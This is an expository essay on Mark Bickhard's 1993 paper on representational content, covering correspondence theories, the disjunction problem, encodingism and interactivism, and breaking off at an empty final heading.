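# Mark Bickhard's "Representational Content in Humans and Machines" (1993)

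## The problem of representational content and the correspondence answer

*Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, by Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, appeared in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in October 1993 (volume 5, issue 4, pages 285–333). It is about what makes a state inside a person, an animal or a computer stand for something outside it. Most theorists of the time held some version of the view that an inner state represents a thing because it corresponds to that thing. A correspondence is any factual link, whether causal, lawful or trained, between a state inside a system and a condition outside it. Bickhard thinks this view cannot be right even in principle. In his view, a system represents its surroundings by having indications of what it could do in them, and these indications can fail in ways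 the system itself can detect. He thinks suitably built machines could represent things this way, but not machines that only take in inputs and never act.

The paper builds on a monograph about psychological development and a book about language, both from 1980, and on Bickhard and Richie's *On the Nature of Representation* (1983), a study of the psychologist James Gibson's theory of perception. Bickhard also wrote a short note in 1991 called "How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content".

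### What content is, and why it needs explaining

When someone thinks about a dog, her brain is in a state that is about a dog rather than a cat. The state of her kidneys, by contrast, isn't about anything. Bickhard calls whatever makes the difference representational content. Content comes before truth, because her belief that there is a dog in the yard has to be about a dog in the yard before it can be true or false. It also comes before attitude, since she can hope for a dog or dread one.

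Naturalists hold that everything will eventually be explained in the way the natural sciences explain things. Their record is good, since fire and life both once seemed to need a special substance and turned out not to. In Bickhard's view, intentionality, or aboutness, is nearly the last phenomenon without such an explanation, and content is the core of it. He points out that dualists, who treat the mind as a separate kind of thing, have no satisfactory account of content either.

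The sign "%" means percent because people settled on using it that way. The content of thoughts can't be explained like this, since people had to be able to think before they could settle on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the percent sign's meaning derived and the meaning of thoughts underived. A naturalist wants to explain underived meaning without using words like "means" and "about". The philosopher Paul Grice's account of what a speaker means may well be true, but it doesn't explain underived meaning, because it relies on the effect the speaker intends to have on an audience, and that intention already has content.

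Computers made the problem pressing for people who weren't philosophers. A program can combine symbols like DOG and BARKS to reach sensible conclusions, which looks like thinking. But it works only on the shapes of the symbols, and it would run the same if the programmer had typed G0047 instead of DOG. The meaning is in the programmer's head. Bickhard mentions two names for what is missing: "the empty symbol problem", for which he cites Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, and "the symbol grounding problem", from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the meaning of a symbol could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where the learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up,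 without ever reaching a meaning.

People often confuse Harnad's symbol grounding problem with John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding them. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle meant his criticism to cover neural networks as well, while Harnad criticized only symbolic programs. Harnad was also more hopeful and thought a hybrid of symbols and networks might solve the problem.

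The correspondence answer is to connect some of these symbols to the world, which is the natural remedy if the trouble is that they connect only to other symbols.

### How a correspondence could do the work

When a woman sees a cow, a state of her brain, X, occurs. According to the simplest correspondence theory, X means *cow* because cows cause X.

In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe gave a good reason for explaining representation in terms of causes. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Causation can therefore determine which twin the photograph represents, while resemblance can't. Causation also requires no convention or interpreter, so a causal account could apply to the brain of an animal that has no conventions.

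Unlike a photograph, which is one step from its subject, a thought about a cow is many steps from the cow. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn give the most careful account of the early steps in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They defended the orthodox view that perception involves inference against Gibson, who held that people perceive their surroundings directly, without inference or mental representations. But as they put it, "Inferences need premises", and not every premise can result from an earlier inference, so they gave transducers the role of starting the process.

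A transducer is usually defined as a mechanism that converts information from one physical form to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw that this definition is far too broad. The art critic Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking, so the whole of Berenson would count as a Leonardo transducer. They proposed a stricter test. A system is a detector for a property P only if it has some state that occurs whenever P occurs, and this would still hold if an experimenter suppressed the other things that normally accompany P.

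When a cow stands in front of the woman in daylight, certain states in her eyes correlate with both the cow and the pattern of light it reflects. Separating the two shows which one her eyes detect. If a good enough hologram supplies the light without the cow, she sees a cow. If the lights are turned off, the cow is still there, but she sees nothing. So her eyes are transducers for properties of the light, not for cows. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a law must link a detector to what it detects. They doubt that there are any laws about grandmothers as such, which is why they think nobody has a grandmother detector. The same presumably applies to cows.

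The perceiver infers the cow from the light, using knowledge (mostly implicit) of how patterns of light correlate with things in the world. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that the correlation alone is not enough, because a creature might register a feature of the light that reliably goes with cows without knowing that it does. They give the example of a bird that flies into a window, even though the light reaching it may be the same light from which a person would infer that glass is there.

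Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory is much better than the slogan that correlation is representation, and critics of the correspondence view should address this version of it. It combines lawful detection of light with inference from what is detected. Fodor and Pylyshyn give conditions for a state to detect light, but they don't explain how a detector's output comes to mean that the light has some property, as it must to serve as a premise. Bickhard criticizes this step. Their topic was perception, however, and Fodor took up the theory of content in later work.

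### The horse on the dark night

In Bickhard's version of a case from Fodor, the woman looks over a gate at a horse one dark night, and X occurs. The obvious interpretation is that she has mistaken the horse for a cow.

The simple theory, on which a state X means whatever causes it, cannot explain how X could be mistaken. If cows cause X in someone, and so does a horse she sees on a dark night, then X means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and her state is accurate when she sees the horse. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. The same reasoning applies to any error, because we can always add whatever caused the wrong state to the list of things the state means.

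A theory on which X can never be false explains something, but it doesn't explain thinking, because thoughts can be false. On such a theory, X is no more a thought than smoke is. Smoke in a forest means fire, in a sense, but it can't be wrong, because if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. The belief that Colleen has measles can be both meaningful and false, and so can the sentence "Colleen has measles".

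Things other than cows and horses can also set off X. A dose of LSD might do it, and so might the question "Which animal gives milk?" (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples for dogs.) And whenever a cow sets off X, so does the image of the cow on the woman's retina, which comes between the cow and X in the causal chain. The theorist has to find some fact that singles out the cow from all these other causes, and has to describe that fact without saying that X is *about* the cow.

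Stampe suggested counting only what causes X under normal conditions. Darkness isn't normal for looking at livestock, so this rule excludes the horse, but it doesn't exclude the retinal image, which is present even in the best light. Fodor also asked why X should still mean *cow* after dark. Even if X means *cow* in daylight, her state on the dark night is an error only if X still means *cow* then, and a rule about daylight doesn't settle that.

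Fodor's own answer, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that the horse's link to X depends on the cow's link, but not the other way around. Horses in the dark set off X only because they look like cows and cows set it off. If cows didn't, horses wouldn't either. But if the woman acquired excellent night vision, horses would stop fooling her and cows would still set off X as before. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. X means the thing whose link to it doesn't depend on another link, and it is an error when something with a dependent link sets X off.

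This is a clever idea with real advantages. It doesn't refer to normal lighting, so X means *cow* at midnight as well as at noon. It also doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation, only on which causal links would survive the loss of which others. It seems to handle the question about milk too, since hearing the question activates X only because X is already tied to cows. The retinal image is harder to handle. Cows activate X *through* the image, so if such images stopped activating X, cows would stop too. The dependence here threatens to run the wrong way, a difficulty Fodor discussed in 1990. Bickhard grants that there must be some asymmetry between correct and incorrect representation, but he denies that Fodor's asymmetry explains content.

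Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan look for the asymmetry in biology. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes a rock hanging from a tree beside a sign explaining that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock also expands slightly in the heat, so anyone with sensitive enough instruments could use it to measure the temperature. A thermometer carries the same information, but showing the temperature is its function and not the rock's, so only the thermometer can misrepresent the temperature.

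Evolution gives parts of organisms functions, much as manufacturers give functions to parts of machines. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that fails to do so is a bad heart. In the same way, a state in a frog's brain represents a fly because the state's biological function is to help the frog survive by catching flies. X would then mean *cow* because its function is to register cows. The theorist could count X as an error when a horse triggers it, because X has occurred without performing its function.

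People probably did not evolve a cow detector, so its function must be able to come from learning as well, which Dretske allows. Millikan focuses on whatever uses the state. On her account, X means *cow* if cows had to be present for that use to succeed in the cases that explain why the mechanism still exists. X could therefore respond to horses more often than to cows and still mean *cow*, just as a nervous animal's alarm can be about predators even if most of its alarms are false. A theory based on correlations would struggle to explain this.

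The appeal to evolution is weakest, as Müller notes, in specifying functions finely enough to yield one particular content. In the frog's pond, the small dark moving things are mostly flies. A frog that snaps at small dark moving things and a frog that snaps at flies eat the same food and leave the same descendants, so it is hard to see how their history could settle whether the state represents flies or small dark moving things. Bickhard rejects the appeal to evolution for different reasons, but he argues against the general idea and cites neither Dretske nor Millikan.

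None of these proposals has won general agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the recurring worry is that each attempt to sort the right causes from the wrong ones presupposes the meaning it is supposed to explain. Bickhard quotes Fodor himself, who wrote in 1990 that there was as yet "no adequate account" of what gives mental representations their meaning.

But suppose one of them works, and X means *cow* because of which causal links would survive the loss of others, or because of what states like X once did for an organism's ancestors. The woman at the gate needn't know about either, and no process in her brain need be sensitive to it. A defender of correspondence can reply that people digested food long before anyone had heard of enzymes, and that perhaps they can likewise have thoughts with content without access to what gives them that content. Fodor and Pylyshyn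 even allow, in a footnote, that the properties transducers detect might be inaccessible to the organism and serve only to help construct its perceptions. But Bickhard describes content from the outset as the system's own knowledge of what its representation is supposed to represent. On that description, a fact that is nowhere available to the woman can't be what gives X its content for her. The two sides could agree about every fact concerning the cow, the horse and the brain and still disagree about whether content must be available to the system that has it.

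## Bickhard's argument that encodings cannot be the basis of representation

Fodor, Dretske and Millikan disagree about which link between a brain state and cows makes the state mean *cow*. Bickhard thinks no such link could give the state its meaning. In his view, anyone who looks for one assumes that all representation consists of encodings, an assumption he calls encodingism. An encoding is a sign that gets its content by standing in for another representation. Morse code is the clearest example.

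Three dots in Morse code stand in for the letter S. This is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. But the dots' content comes only from the letter. As Bickhard points out in *Whither Representation?* (1998), people who use the code must already know the patterns of dots and dashes, the letters, and which pattern goes with which letter. They can learn a great deal from a telegram, but the code doesn't enable them to represent anything they couldn't already represent.

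Bickhard's argument that not everything could be like Morse code goes as follows:

1. An encoding has content only because it borrows it from another representation that already has it.
2. The borrowing can pass through several levels, with X standing in for Y and Y for Z. It can't go on forever, because then no level would have any content to lend.
3. So there is a lowest level, whose elements borrow from no other representation.
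4. If encodingism is true, the elements of the lowest level are encodings too, and each gets its content by standing in for some representation.
5. Take one of these elements, X. There is no other representation for X to stand in for, so it can only stand in for itself.
6. "X stands in for X" gives X no content. So X is not an encoding after all, which contradicts step 4.

He concludes that encodingism is logically incoherent, which is worse than being false.

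The argument is valid, but it shows only that some representations must get their content in some way other than borrowing it. That rules out a mind in which every sign is defined by other signs, as in the Chinese/Chinese dictionary. But Fodor, Dretske and Millikan never believed in such a mind. None of them thinks that a brain state means *cow* because it abbreviates some other sign for cows. The regress is a problem for their theories only if a state that corresponds to cows is an encoding in Bickhard's sense.

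### Standing for and standing in for

The obvious reply to step 5 is that X can stand for cows instead of for another representation. Cows aren't signs, so the borrowing of content would end with them.

Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen distinguish standing *in* for something from standing *for* it in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, the 1995 book that extended Bickhard's 1993 paper. Standing in for something is a relation between two signs, and anyone who knows both signs can set it up. Standing for a cow means representing a cow. So saying that X stands for cows repeats that X has content without explaining how it got that content.

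In 1993, Bickhard argued that a definition gives a symbol only the content of the word or thought used to define it. Suppose a programmer writes that X represents cows. He has to use the word "cow", or at least the thought, to say which animals he means. His definition therefore amounts to "X stands in for 'cow'", even though it looks like a link between a symbol and some animals.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to give X its content by declaring what it represents, but it doesn't yet answer Fodor or Dretske. They say that X stands for cows because of some causal or historical fact, and they try to describe that fact without using words like "represents". If they succeed, they have explained how X stands for cows. Bickhard therefore needs a separate argument that no correspondence could be enough for representation.

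### The frog and the observer

A biologist finds that a certain pattern of activity occurs in a frog's retina whenever a certain pattern of light reaches its eye. The frog then flicks out its tongue and eats a fly. The biologist concludes that the activity encodes the light.

Bickhard thinks that an observer who says activity in a frog's retina represents light has credited the frog with her own knowledge. She can examine both the retina and the light, so she can discover that the two are correlated. The frog has only the activity, and nothing in the frog represents the light or its link to the activity. Bickhard calls this kind of content observer semantics because it exists only for someone who can see both the system and its environment. The same is true of machines. A designer decides what a machine's state will correspond to, a user learns it, and an observer works it out, but in each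 case the knowledge belongs to a person outside the system.

Bickhard doesn't deny that the link is real, or that the frog would starve without it. The biologist has explained part of how frogs catch flies, but he thinks she hasn't explained how anything could be about light for the frog.

This case is hard to judge because most of us already assume that frogs represent something. In a camera, the laws of optics link the image at the back to the scene in front, but no one thinks the image represents the scene to the camera. So a lawful link can't be enough for content. Such links are also far too common, since every law of nature creates an endless supply of them. Smoke is linked to fire, and the neutrinos that reach the earth are linked to fusion in the sun, but they represent these things only to people who can already think about fire and fusion.

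Bickhard turns this into a dilemma. If the frog doesn't know what its retinal activity corresponds to, the activity has no content for the frog. If the frog does know, it could already represent the light, so the correspondence didn't give it that ability.

Bickhard makes the same objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn's transducers. States of the eye vary with properties of the light, but he argues that this variation does not justify the further claim that the eye registers *that the light has those properties*.

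The same gap appears in a 1986 paper in which Fodor denied that paramecia, single-celled organisms that respond selectively to their surroundings, have mental representations. His reason was that they transduce properties of the environment but never infer anything from them. People do make inferences, and on Fodor's theory those inferences start from what their transducers produce, so the products must already be representations. Bickhard asks what is special about human transducers. They are no more lawful than a paramecium's, neither kind involves inference, and the inferences people go on to make can't change what their transducers produced. So if transduction is enough to produce representations, paramecia have them too, and if it isn't, people must get theirs in some other way.

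Millikan could resist that last step, because on her theory the content of a state depends on what uses it, so similar transducers could produce a representation in one animal and not in another. Fodor can't easily say this, since his theory explains content by its causes rather than its uses.

Other theorists had also appealed to use. A state of the retina corresponds to surfaces, patterns of light, events among the electrons in those surfaces, and much else. Radu Bogdan and Brian Cantwell Smith suggested that the state represents whichever of these the animal's behavior is suited to. Bickhard replies that this would work only if all the candidates were already representations and we just had to pick the right one.

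Bickhard has a neater counterexample to Fodor's asymmetric dependence. A control molecule fits into a receptor on a cell's surface and sets off processes inside. A poison molecule that partly mimics it fits the same receptor and sets off the same processes. The poison's effect depends on the control molecule's effect, but not the other way around, just as the horse's link to X depends on the cow's. Yet nothing in the cell is *about* the control molecule, and the cell hasn't mistaken one molecule for the other the way the woman mistook the horse for a cow.

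A defender of the theory could insist that the cell does represent the molecule in some minimal way, but that seems a lot to accept just to keep the theory. The example makes it likely that, as Bickhard says, asymmetric dependence can at most separate correct from incorrect uses of states that have content for some other reason.

### Checking, copying and emergence

Bickhard thinks that several older arguments about knowledge involve the same circularity, including the argument for skepticism. If the woman at the gate has contact with the animal only through encodings, she can't compare an encoding with the animal itself. She can test what follows from the encoding, for instance by walking closer, but she learns the result through more encodings. Skeptics conclude that she can never justify her beliefs about the world. Some idealists go further and conclude that there is no reason to believe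 in a world apart from our representations. Bickhard thinks both conclusions follow only if encodingism is true.

Perhaps they do, but this is a problem about knowledge, and a theory of content could be correct despite it. X could mean *cow* even if nobody could ever check for cows.

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget objected to the idea that our knowledge of the world is a copy of it, because we would have to know the world already to make the copy. This is true of a painter, who has to look at the sitter, but not of all copies. A foot pressed into mud leaves an excellent copy, and no knowledge of feet is needed to make it. A defender of correspondence could say that experience or evolution shapes the brain as a foot shapes mud. But the footprint doesn't represent a foot to the mud, so this defense has the same problem as the camera example.

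Bickhard's argument from emergence is the best of the three. There were no representations at the Big Bang and there are some now, so representation must have arisen from things that were not representations. Encodings can't arise that way, because each gets its content from an earlier representation. Combining basic encodings doesn't help, since the basic ones have to exist first. Bickhard compares encodingism to the old theories that explained fire by phlogiston and heat by caloric, which could explain things as mixtures of basic substances but couldn't explain where those substances came from.

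Bickhard uses this argument against Fodor's claim that all basic concepts are innate. Fodor thought that to learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test it, and that anyone who can form the hypothesis must already have the concept. He concluded that basic concepts can't be learned. Bickhard thinks the problem is real but lies in Fodor's theory of representation, not in theories of learning. He asks of the innate content, "from where did evolution get it?", since evolution would also need a source for it.

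Fodor could reply that evolution doesn't test hypotheses, as he thought learners do. A series of mutations could wire a brain so that its states depended on cows in the right way, without anyone having the concept of a cow beforehand. But if such wiring is enough for content, it shouldn't matter whether genes or experience produced it, and Fodor loses his reason for thinking that basic concepts must be innate. Either way, calling a concept innate doesn't explain how it has content.

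The emergence argument is much weaker against correspondence theories that don't rely on innate content. Millikan derives content from natural selection, which doesn't represent anything, so she can claim to have explained how content emerged.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that this claim is premature. Wu separates the question of what determines a representational state's content from the question of how any physical system first came to have such states. Wu grants that selection is not itself representational, but argues that Millikan's kind of theory applies only where some mechanism already uses a state to guide behavior, and the first appearance of that kind of use is what needed explaining. Millikan could answer that a muscle "uses" a nerve signal when it contracts, and that a muscle is not representational. In any case, Wu's objection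 is milder than Bickhard's, because Wu thinks these theories fail to explain the origin of representation but doesn't claim that they are self-contradictory.

### Does a thinker have to know what her thoughts are about?

The regress argument shows that not all representations can get their content from other representations, and the camera example shows that a lawful link alone isn't enough for content. Most of Bickhard's opponents would accept both points. To conclude that the frog's retinal activity has no content, or that no causal or historical condition could give it any, he also needs the premise that content must be available to the system that has it.

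Externalists reject that premise. They hold that what someone's thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside her, which she may not know. Millikan, an externalist and a leading teleosemanticist (someone who explains content by biological function), argues that such a requirement would make thought impossible.

In *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, Millikan (1993) argues against the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that nobody can make a judgment without knowing what it is about. If thinking of Alice consisted partly in knowing that one is thinking of her, it would require a second thought of Alice, because knowing this involves thinking of her. The second thought would require a third for the same reason, and so on. Thinking of Alice must therefore come first, just as people have to be hungry before they can know that they are. Knowing that one is thinking of Alice also takes an ability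 to think about thoughts, and Millikan cites evidence that children don't have this until well after they can speak fluently.

*How We Make Our Ideas Clear* (1998) extends the point to theories of content. If people had to judge how their thoughts were causally or historically related to cows before they could think about cows, they would need a concept of cows in order to get one. So a thinker can't tell just by reflecting whether her thoughts have content. That depends on facts about the world, and the right history might be what gives a "barren" mental state meaning.

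Bickhard and Millikan have found nearly the same regress. If a correspondence gave someone content only once she knew what it was a correspondence with, she would need the content before she could have it. Millikan concludes that she doesn't have to know what the correspondence is with, while Bickhard concludes that correspondence isn't the source of content. The regress is compatible with both conclusions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

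On a charitable reading, Bickhard means that whatever gives a state its content must be part of the system's own workings and able to affect what the system does. This requirement doesn't lead to a regress, because meeting it doesn't take a further thought. If he meant instead that the frog needs a second thought about what its first thought corresponds to, Millikan would be right, and no theory could meet that demand, including Bickhard's own.

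Millikan agrees that thinking of Alice takes more than a disposition to have thoughts that Alice causes. She says it takes know-how. A person knows what she is thinking of if she can recognize when she is thinking of the same thing again. She uses this ability when she infers from "Bill is older than Sam" and "Sam is older than Tom" that Bill is older than Tom, since she has to treat both thoughts of Sam as thoughts of one person. But for Millikan, whether someone has this ability depends on history, namely on what evolution or learning designed her mechanisms to do. The philosopher Gareth Evans, whom Millikan discusses at length, was closer to Bickhard. He denied that an idea could be about Alice because of a causal link that the thinker had no access to. He thought that what an idea is about had to depend on what the thinker could and couldn't do at the time.

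### Whether selection history can give a state content now

*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) lists Millikan, Dretske, David Papineau, Karen Neander, Nicholas Shea and Justin Garson among the large majority of teleosemanticists who think that biological functions depend on history. Bickhard's objection to historical functions therefore applies to most of the field.

Bickhard asks us to consider an animal that comes into existence by accident. If it were a frog identical to an ordinary one, molecule for molecule, it would catch flies just as well. But it would have no ancestors, so on a historical theory its eyes would have no function and its retinal activity would have no content. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using Swampman, a duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance after lightning strikes a swamp. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which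 defends the historical view, reports an informal survey in which naturalist philosophers gave this case as their main reason for not accepting the view.

Bickhard's deepest objection, which he makes in an endnote, is that having the right ancestors makes no difference to anything a frog does now. This objection doesn't depend on intuitions about swamp cases. A biologist who knew two frogs' ancestry could say that only one frog's eyes had a function, but this wouldn't change how either frog behaved. So Bickhard thinks that historical functions, like correspondences, matter only to observers. He adds that historical theories don't explain why helping one's ancestors survive should count as a function.

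The claim about observers goes too far. A fossil is a fossil because an animal died, and a stone that happened to form in the same shape isn't one. This was true before anybody studied fossils. A fact about the past can be real without making any difference to what happens now.

But content seems to be more than a label for where a state came from. If the woman shuts the gate because she believes there is a cow in the field, we want the content of her belief to help explain why she shut it. Her nerves and muscles would have done the same thing whatever their history. The teleosemanticist can reply that history explains why she has nerves and muscles that work this way, and that content doesn't have to explain more than that. Bickhard wants content to make a difference at the moment she acts. His objection works if he is right to want that, which is again the premise about availability.

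Bickhard and Millikan may disagree less about the frog than this suggests. In *Levels of Representationality*, Bickhard says that when an animal does something that works only under certain conditions, its behavior presupposes those conditions. The frog's tongue-flick presupposes that the moving dot is food. He cites Millikan for the point that such presuppositions tend to be true in the places where a species normally lives, and he agrees that they played a part in the selection of the mechanism. But he won't call the presupposition a full belief that the dot is a fly. Millikan would say that the frog's state represents a fly, but her account doesn't depend on any facts about the frog that Bickhard would deny.

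## Bickhard's alternative and the error a system can detect for itself

In Bickhard's view, which he calls interactivism, a frog with a fly in front of it represents that it could now flick its tongue and eat. This representation is about what would happen next, whereas a correspondence links a state to whatever caused it. The frog can therefore find out for itself that it was wrong, by flicking its tongue and catching nothing.

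Describing this with words like "expects" and "wants" assumes that the frog already has states with content. Bickhard therefore has to describe the frog's expectations and goals without assuming any representations, and he tries to do so using only switches.

### Switches, final states and strategies

Contrary to the usual view, Bickhard holds that a system can have a goal without representing what it is aiming at. A goal can be just a switch that depends on conditions inside the system and keeps turning on some activity until those conditions hold. In a thermostat, the temperature of the room bends a metal strip, which turns the furnace on or off. The thermostat works without any description of a warm room. Similarly, a nervous system can respond to the level of sugar in the blood without representing sugar.

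The system also needs a way to sort its surroundings. A differentiator is a process that interacts with the environment and ends in one of several final states, depending partly on what the environment is like. If the possible final states are A and B, we can call every environment that would leave the differentiator in A an A-type environment, though the system has no information about what these environments have in common. Bickhard compares this to geometry, where a set of axioms picks out whatever structures satisfy it without describing each one.

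State A does correspond to something outside, but Bickhard thinks most theorists would be wrong to say that A represents it. On his account, a retina or a trained neural network is just a differentiator. It takes in inputs and doesn't act, and it sorts things without representing them.

Finally, the system needs strategies for reaching the goal. Bickhard imagines two, arbitrarily named S120 and S137. Final state A makes S120 available, and final state B makes S137 available. He calls this a functional indication. A doesn't force the system to run S120, because the system runs it only if the goal is active, and in a more complicated system A might make several strategies available at once.

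A system with this organization acts as if S120 will work whenever its differentiator ends in A. Bickhard expresses this implicit claim as "A-type environments are S120-type environments". The claim can be false, because S120 may not work in every environment that produces A. If the system runs S120 and never reaches any of the states in which S120 normally ends, perhaps because it gets stuck in a loop, that environment is a counterexample to the claim. The system is then in a different condition than if S120 had worked, and this difference can trigger something else, such as a search for a better strategy.

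According to Bickhard, this is already representation, and its content comes from the indication rather than the differentiator. When A makes S120 available, the system attributes to its environment the property of being somewhere S120 would work.

### A hungry frog

In a later chapter, *Interactivism*, Bickhard applies the same structure to a frog. Suppose low blood sugar activates the frog's goal. Its visual system ends in state A when a fly is to its left and in state B when a fly is to its right. State A makes a tongue flick to the left available, and state B makes one to the right available. A hungry frog in state A flicks left.

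The frog will starve unless state A occurs mostly when flies are present, but it can benefit from this correlation without representing it. As Bickhard puts it in *Interaction and Representation*, "The frog represents potentialities for tongue-flicking-and-eating, not flies."

A real frog might have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. It can't just respond to each of these as it comes. It needs some way to register what it could do before acting, and some way to choose. Bickhard thinks it chooses by the outcomes it anticipates. These outcomes have to be states of the frog. If they were events in the pond, the frog would have to represent those events to anticipate them, and the theory would be circular. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard shows that a robot needs little to anticipate outcomes this way. One pointer refers to a subroutine the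 robot could run, and another to a place in its memory that will contain a 1 if the subroutine succeeds.

In 1993, Bickhard distinguished two ways for such a system to go wrong. If the frog flicks left and catches nothing, the strategy has reached none of its end states, and the claim that this was a place for flicking left was false. But a strategy can also reach one of its end states without satisfying the goal, which Bickhard calls an instrumental error. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote Fodor's remark that frogs can't tell flies from BB pellets. If the frog catches and swallows a pellet, the flick has succeeded, but the frog's blood sugar doesn't rise and the goal stays active.

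The kind of error the pellet involves depends on where the frog's strategy ends. If it ends with swallowing, the frog did something useless but made no false claim about its surroundings. If it ends with nourishment, the frog's claim about its surroundings was false. Only the frog's wiring could settle where the strategy ends, which is a strength of the theory because a biologist can at least investigate the wiring.

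The theory also gives a different account of the woman who takes a horse for a cow on a dark night. Her state X is the final state of a differentiator and has no content, so Bickhard doesn't have to say whether it means *cow* or *cow or horse on a dark night*. The content is in what X indicates she could do, such as milk the animal. If she tries to milk it and the horse kicks her, she discovers her mistake. This is why Bickhard considers the disjunction problem a red herring.

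But this solution misses some errors. If the horse is a mare with a foal, she may be able to milk it. Then the claim that she could milk the animal was true, although she was still wrong to think it was a cow. To think about cows, and not just about things she can milk, she needs many more indications.

Bickhard illustrates his account of objects with a toy block. The block offers a child many possible actions, and each leads to the others. If she can see the front, for example, she can turn the block over and see the back. The whole set of possibilities survives when she drops the block or puts it away, but not when someone burns it. Following Piaget, Bickhard proposes that for the child the block is this stable pattern of indications of what she can do. Representing numbers requires a second system that interacts with the first. If the first system tries everything three times before giving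 up, the second can detect this and so represent the number three. Bickhard admits that these are sketches, and they are far from a theory of thoughts about cows, let alone electrons.

A frog has no access to much of what its indications presuppose, such as whether there is something edible within reach. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard identifies content with these presuppositions, so on his theory, as on Millikan's, an animal can't inspect the content of its own states. But the frog can detect whether its tongue flick worked. Bickhard's theory therefore requires that an animal be able to register the failure of what it represents, but not that it have any fuller access to the content.

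### Failing without anyone to judge

So far, "work" and "fail" have gone unexplained. When a dam diverts a river, we don't say that the river has failed to reach the sea. A thermostat in a cold room has failed, but only because people wanted the room warm. If the frog's tongue-flick counts as a failure only because a biologist judges it to be one, then the frog's representations exist only for the biologist, and Bickhard is left with the observer semantics he set out to avoid. Since he also rejects the appeal to evolutionary history, he needs a standard of success that exists in the present.

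Bickhard starts with a flame, which, unlike a rock, exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. A flame must stay hot enough to keep burning, and it produces that heat itself. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) adds that a candle flame also melts the wax it will burn next and draws in fresh oxygen. He calls such a system self-maintaining. On his account, a process serves a function for a system when it helps keep that system in existence. The heat helps keep the flame burning whatever anyone thinks about it, so its function doesn't depend on what anyone thinks either.

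A flame, however, can do nothing else when the wax runs out, whereas a bacterium has more than one way of keeping itself going and switches between them as its surroundings change. In an example Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming as long as the concentration of sugar is rising, and tumbles when it is falling. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. Representation begins here, because a system that switches in this way has a primitive differentiator and primitive indications, and choosing badly affects whether it survives.

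This account gives the right answer about the frog that comes into existence by accident. The heart keeps the frog alive, so it serves a function, whatever the frog's history. It is harder to explain why a diseased kidney that filters nothing still has the function of filtering. Bickhard replies that the kidney has this function because the other organs depend on it to filter the blood and cannot work unless something does.

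The account also seems to imply functions where there are none. A limp may save a man's life by keeping him out of a war, but that is not its function. The historical theory easily avoids this problem, since nobody's ancestors survived because of limps like his. In a footnote, Bickhard calls accidental contributions an "interesting challenge" and says he addresses it elsewhere. Until there is a convincing answer, it isn't clear that present facts alone can set the standard for success and failure.

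### From a heading to a criterion

In his 1993 paper, Bickhard wrote that a strategy's failure is "detectable and functionally available to the system itself", and he presented this as an advantage of his model. The passage on how a system detects its own failures has the heading "Error of the System, by the System, and for the System". The paper doesn't use the phrase "system detectable error", but it contains the idea.

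In later papers, he turned it into a test that any theory of representation has to pass. *Interaction and Representation* calls the test "system detectable error". Philosophers had spent years trying to explain how a representation could be false at all. Bickhard also required that the system that has the representation be able to detect that it is false. He argued that the theories of Fodor, Dretske and Millikan all fail the test. On Millikan's theory, he says, a frog could detect an error only by comparing what its state is responding to now with what such states did for its ancestors, which no frog can do.

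Bickhard has two main reasons for thinking the test is fair. First, animals learn from their mistakes, which they couldn't do if they never detected any. Second, nothing can be true *for* a system unless it could also be false for that system.

The test gives Bickhard another reply to the skeptic who says we can never check our representations against the world. If that were so, Bickhard argues, nobody could learn from error, and people obviously do. On his account, we check our representations by acting on them and seeing what happens.

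This works against a skeptic who says we can never discover *any* of our errors, but it does much less against the usual skeptic, who says we might be dreaming. In Bickhard's model, a strategy succeeds when the system reaches a certain internal state, and a sufficiently good dream could presumably produce that state too. So although a dreamer could learn from a failure that something was wrong, she couldn't conclude from a success that she was awake.

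The argument against Millikan also has a gap, because what makes something an error can differ from how somebody discovers it. A watch is wrong when it differs from the official time, but its owner may find this out by missing a train. Millikan could likewise say that history makes the frog's state false when it snaps at a pellet, and that the frog detects from its continued hunger that something has gone wrong. She would need to explain how this detection works, but her theory doesn't rule out an explanation.

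Krystyna Bielecka offers such an account in *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019). She agrees with Bickhard that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan don't explain how a system detects its own errors. But she keeps the view that content depends on biological function, and proposes that a system detects errors when its representations fail to cohere with each other. If the woman at the gate takes the animal for a cow and then hears it neigh, she can tell that something is wrong without comparing either representation with the animal. However, representations can agree with each other and all be false. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, extends the role of coherence from detecting errors to acquiring and revising representations, and argues that the apparent counterexamples don't undermine it.

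If Bielecka's approach works, then the test is a good one, but interactivism isn't the only theory that can pass it.

### Is this enough for representation?

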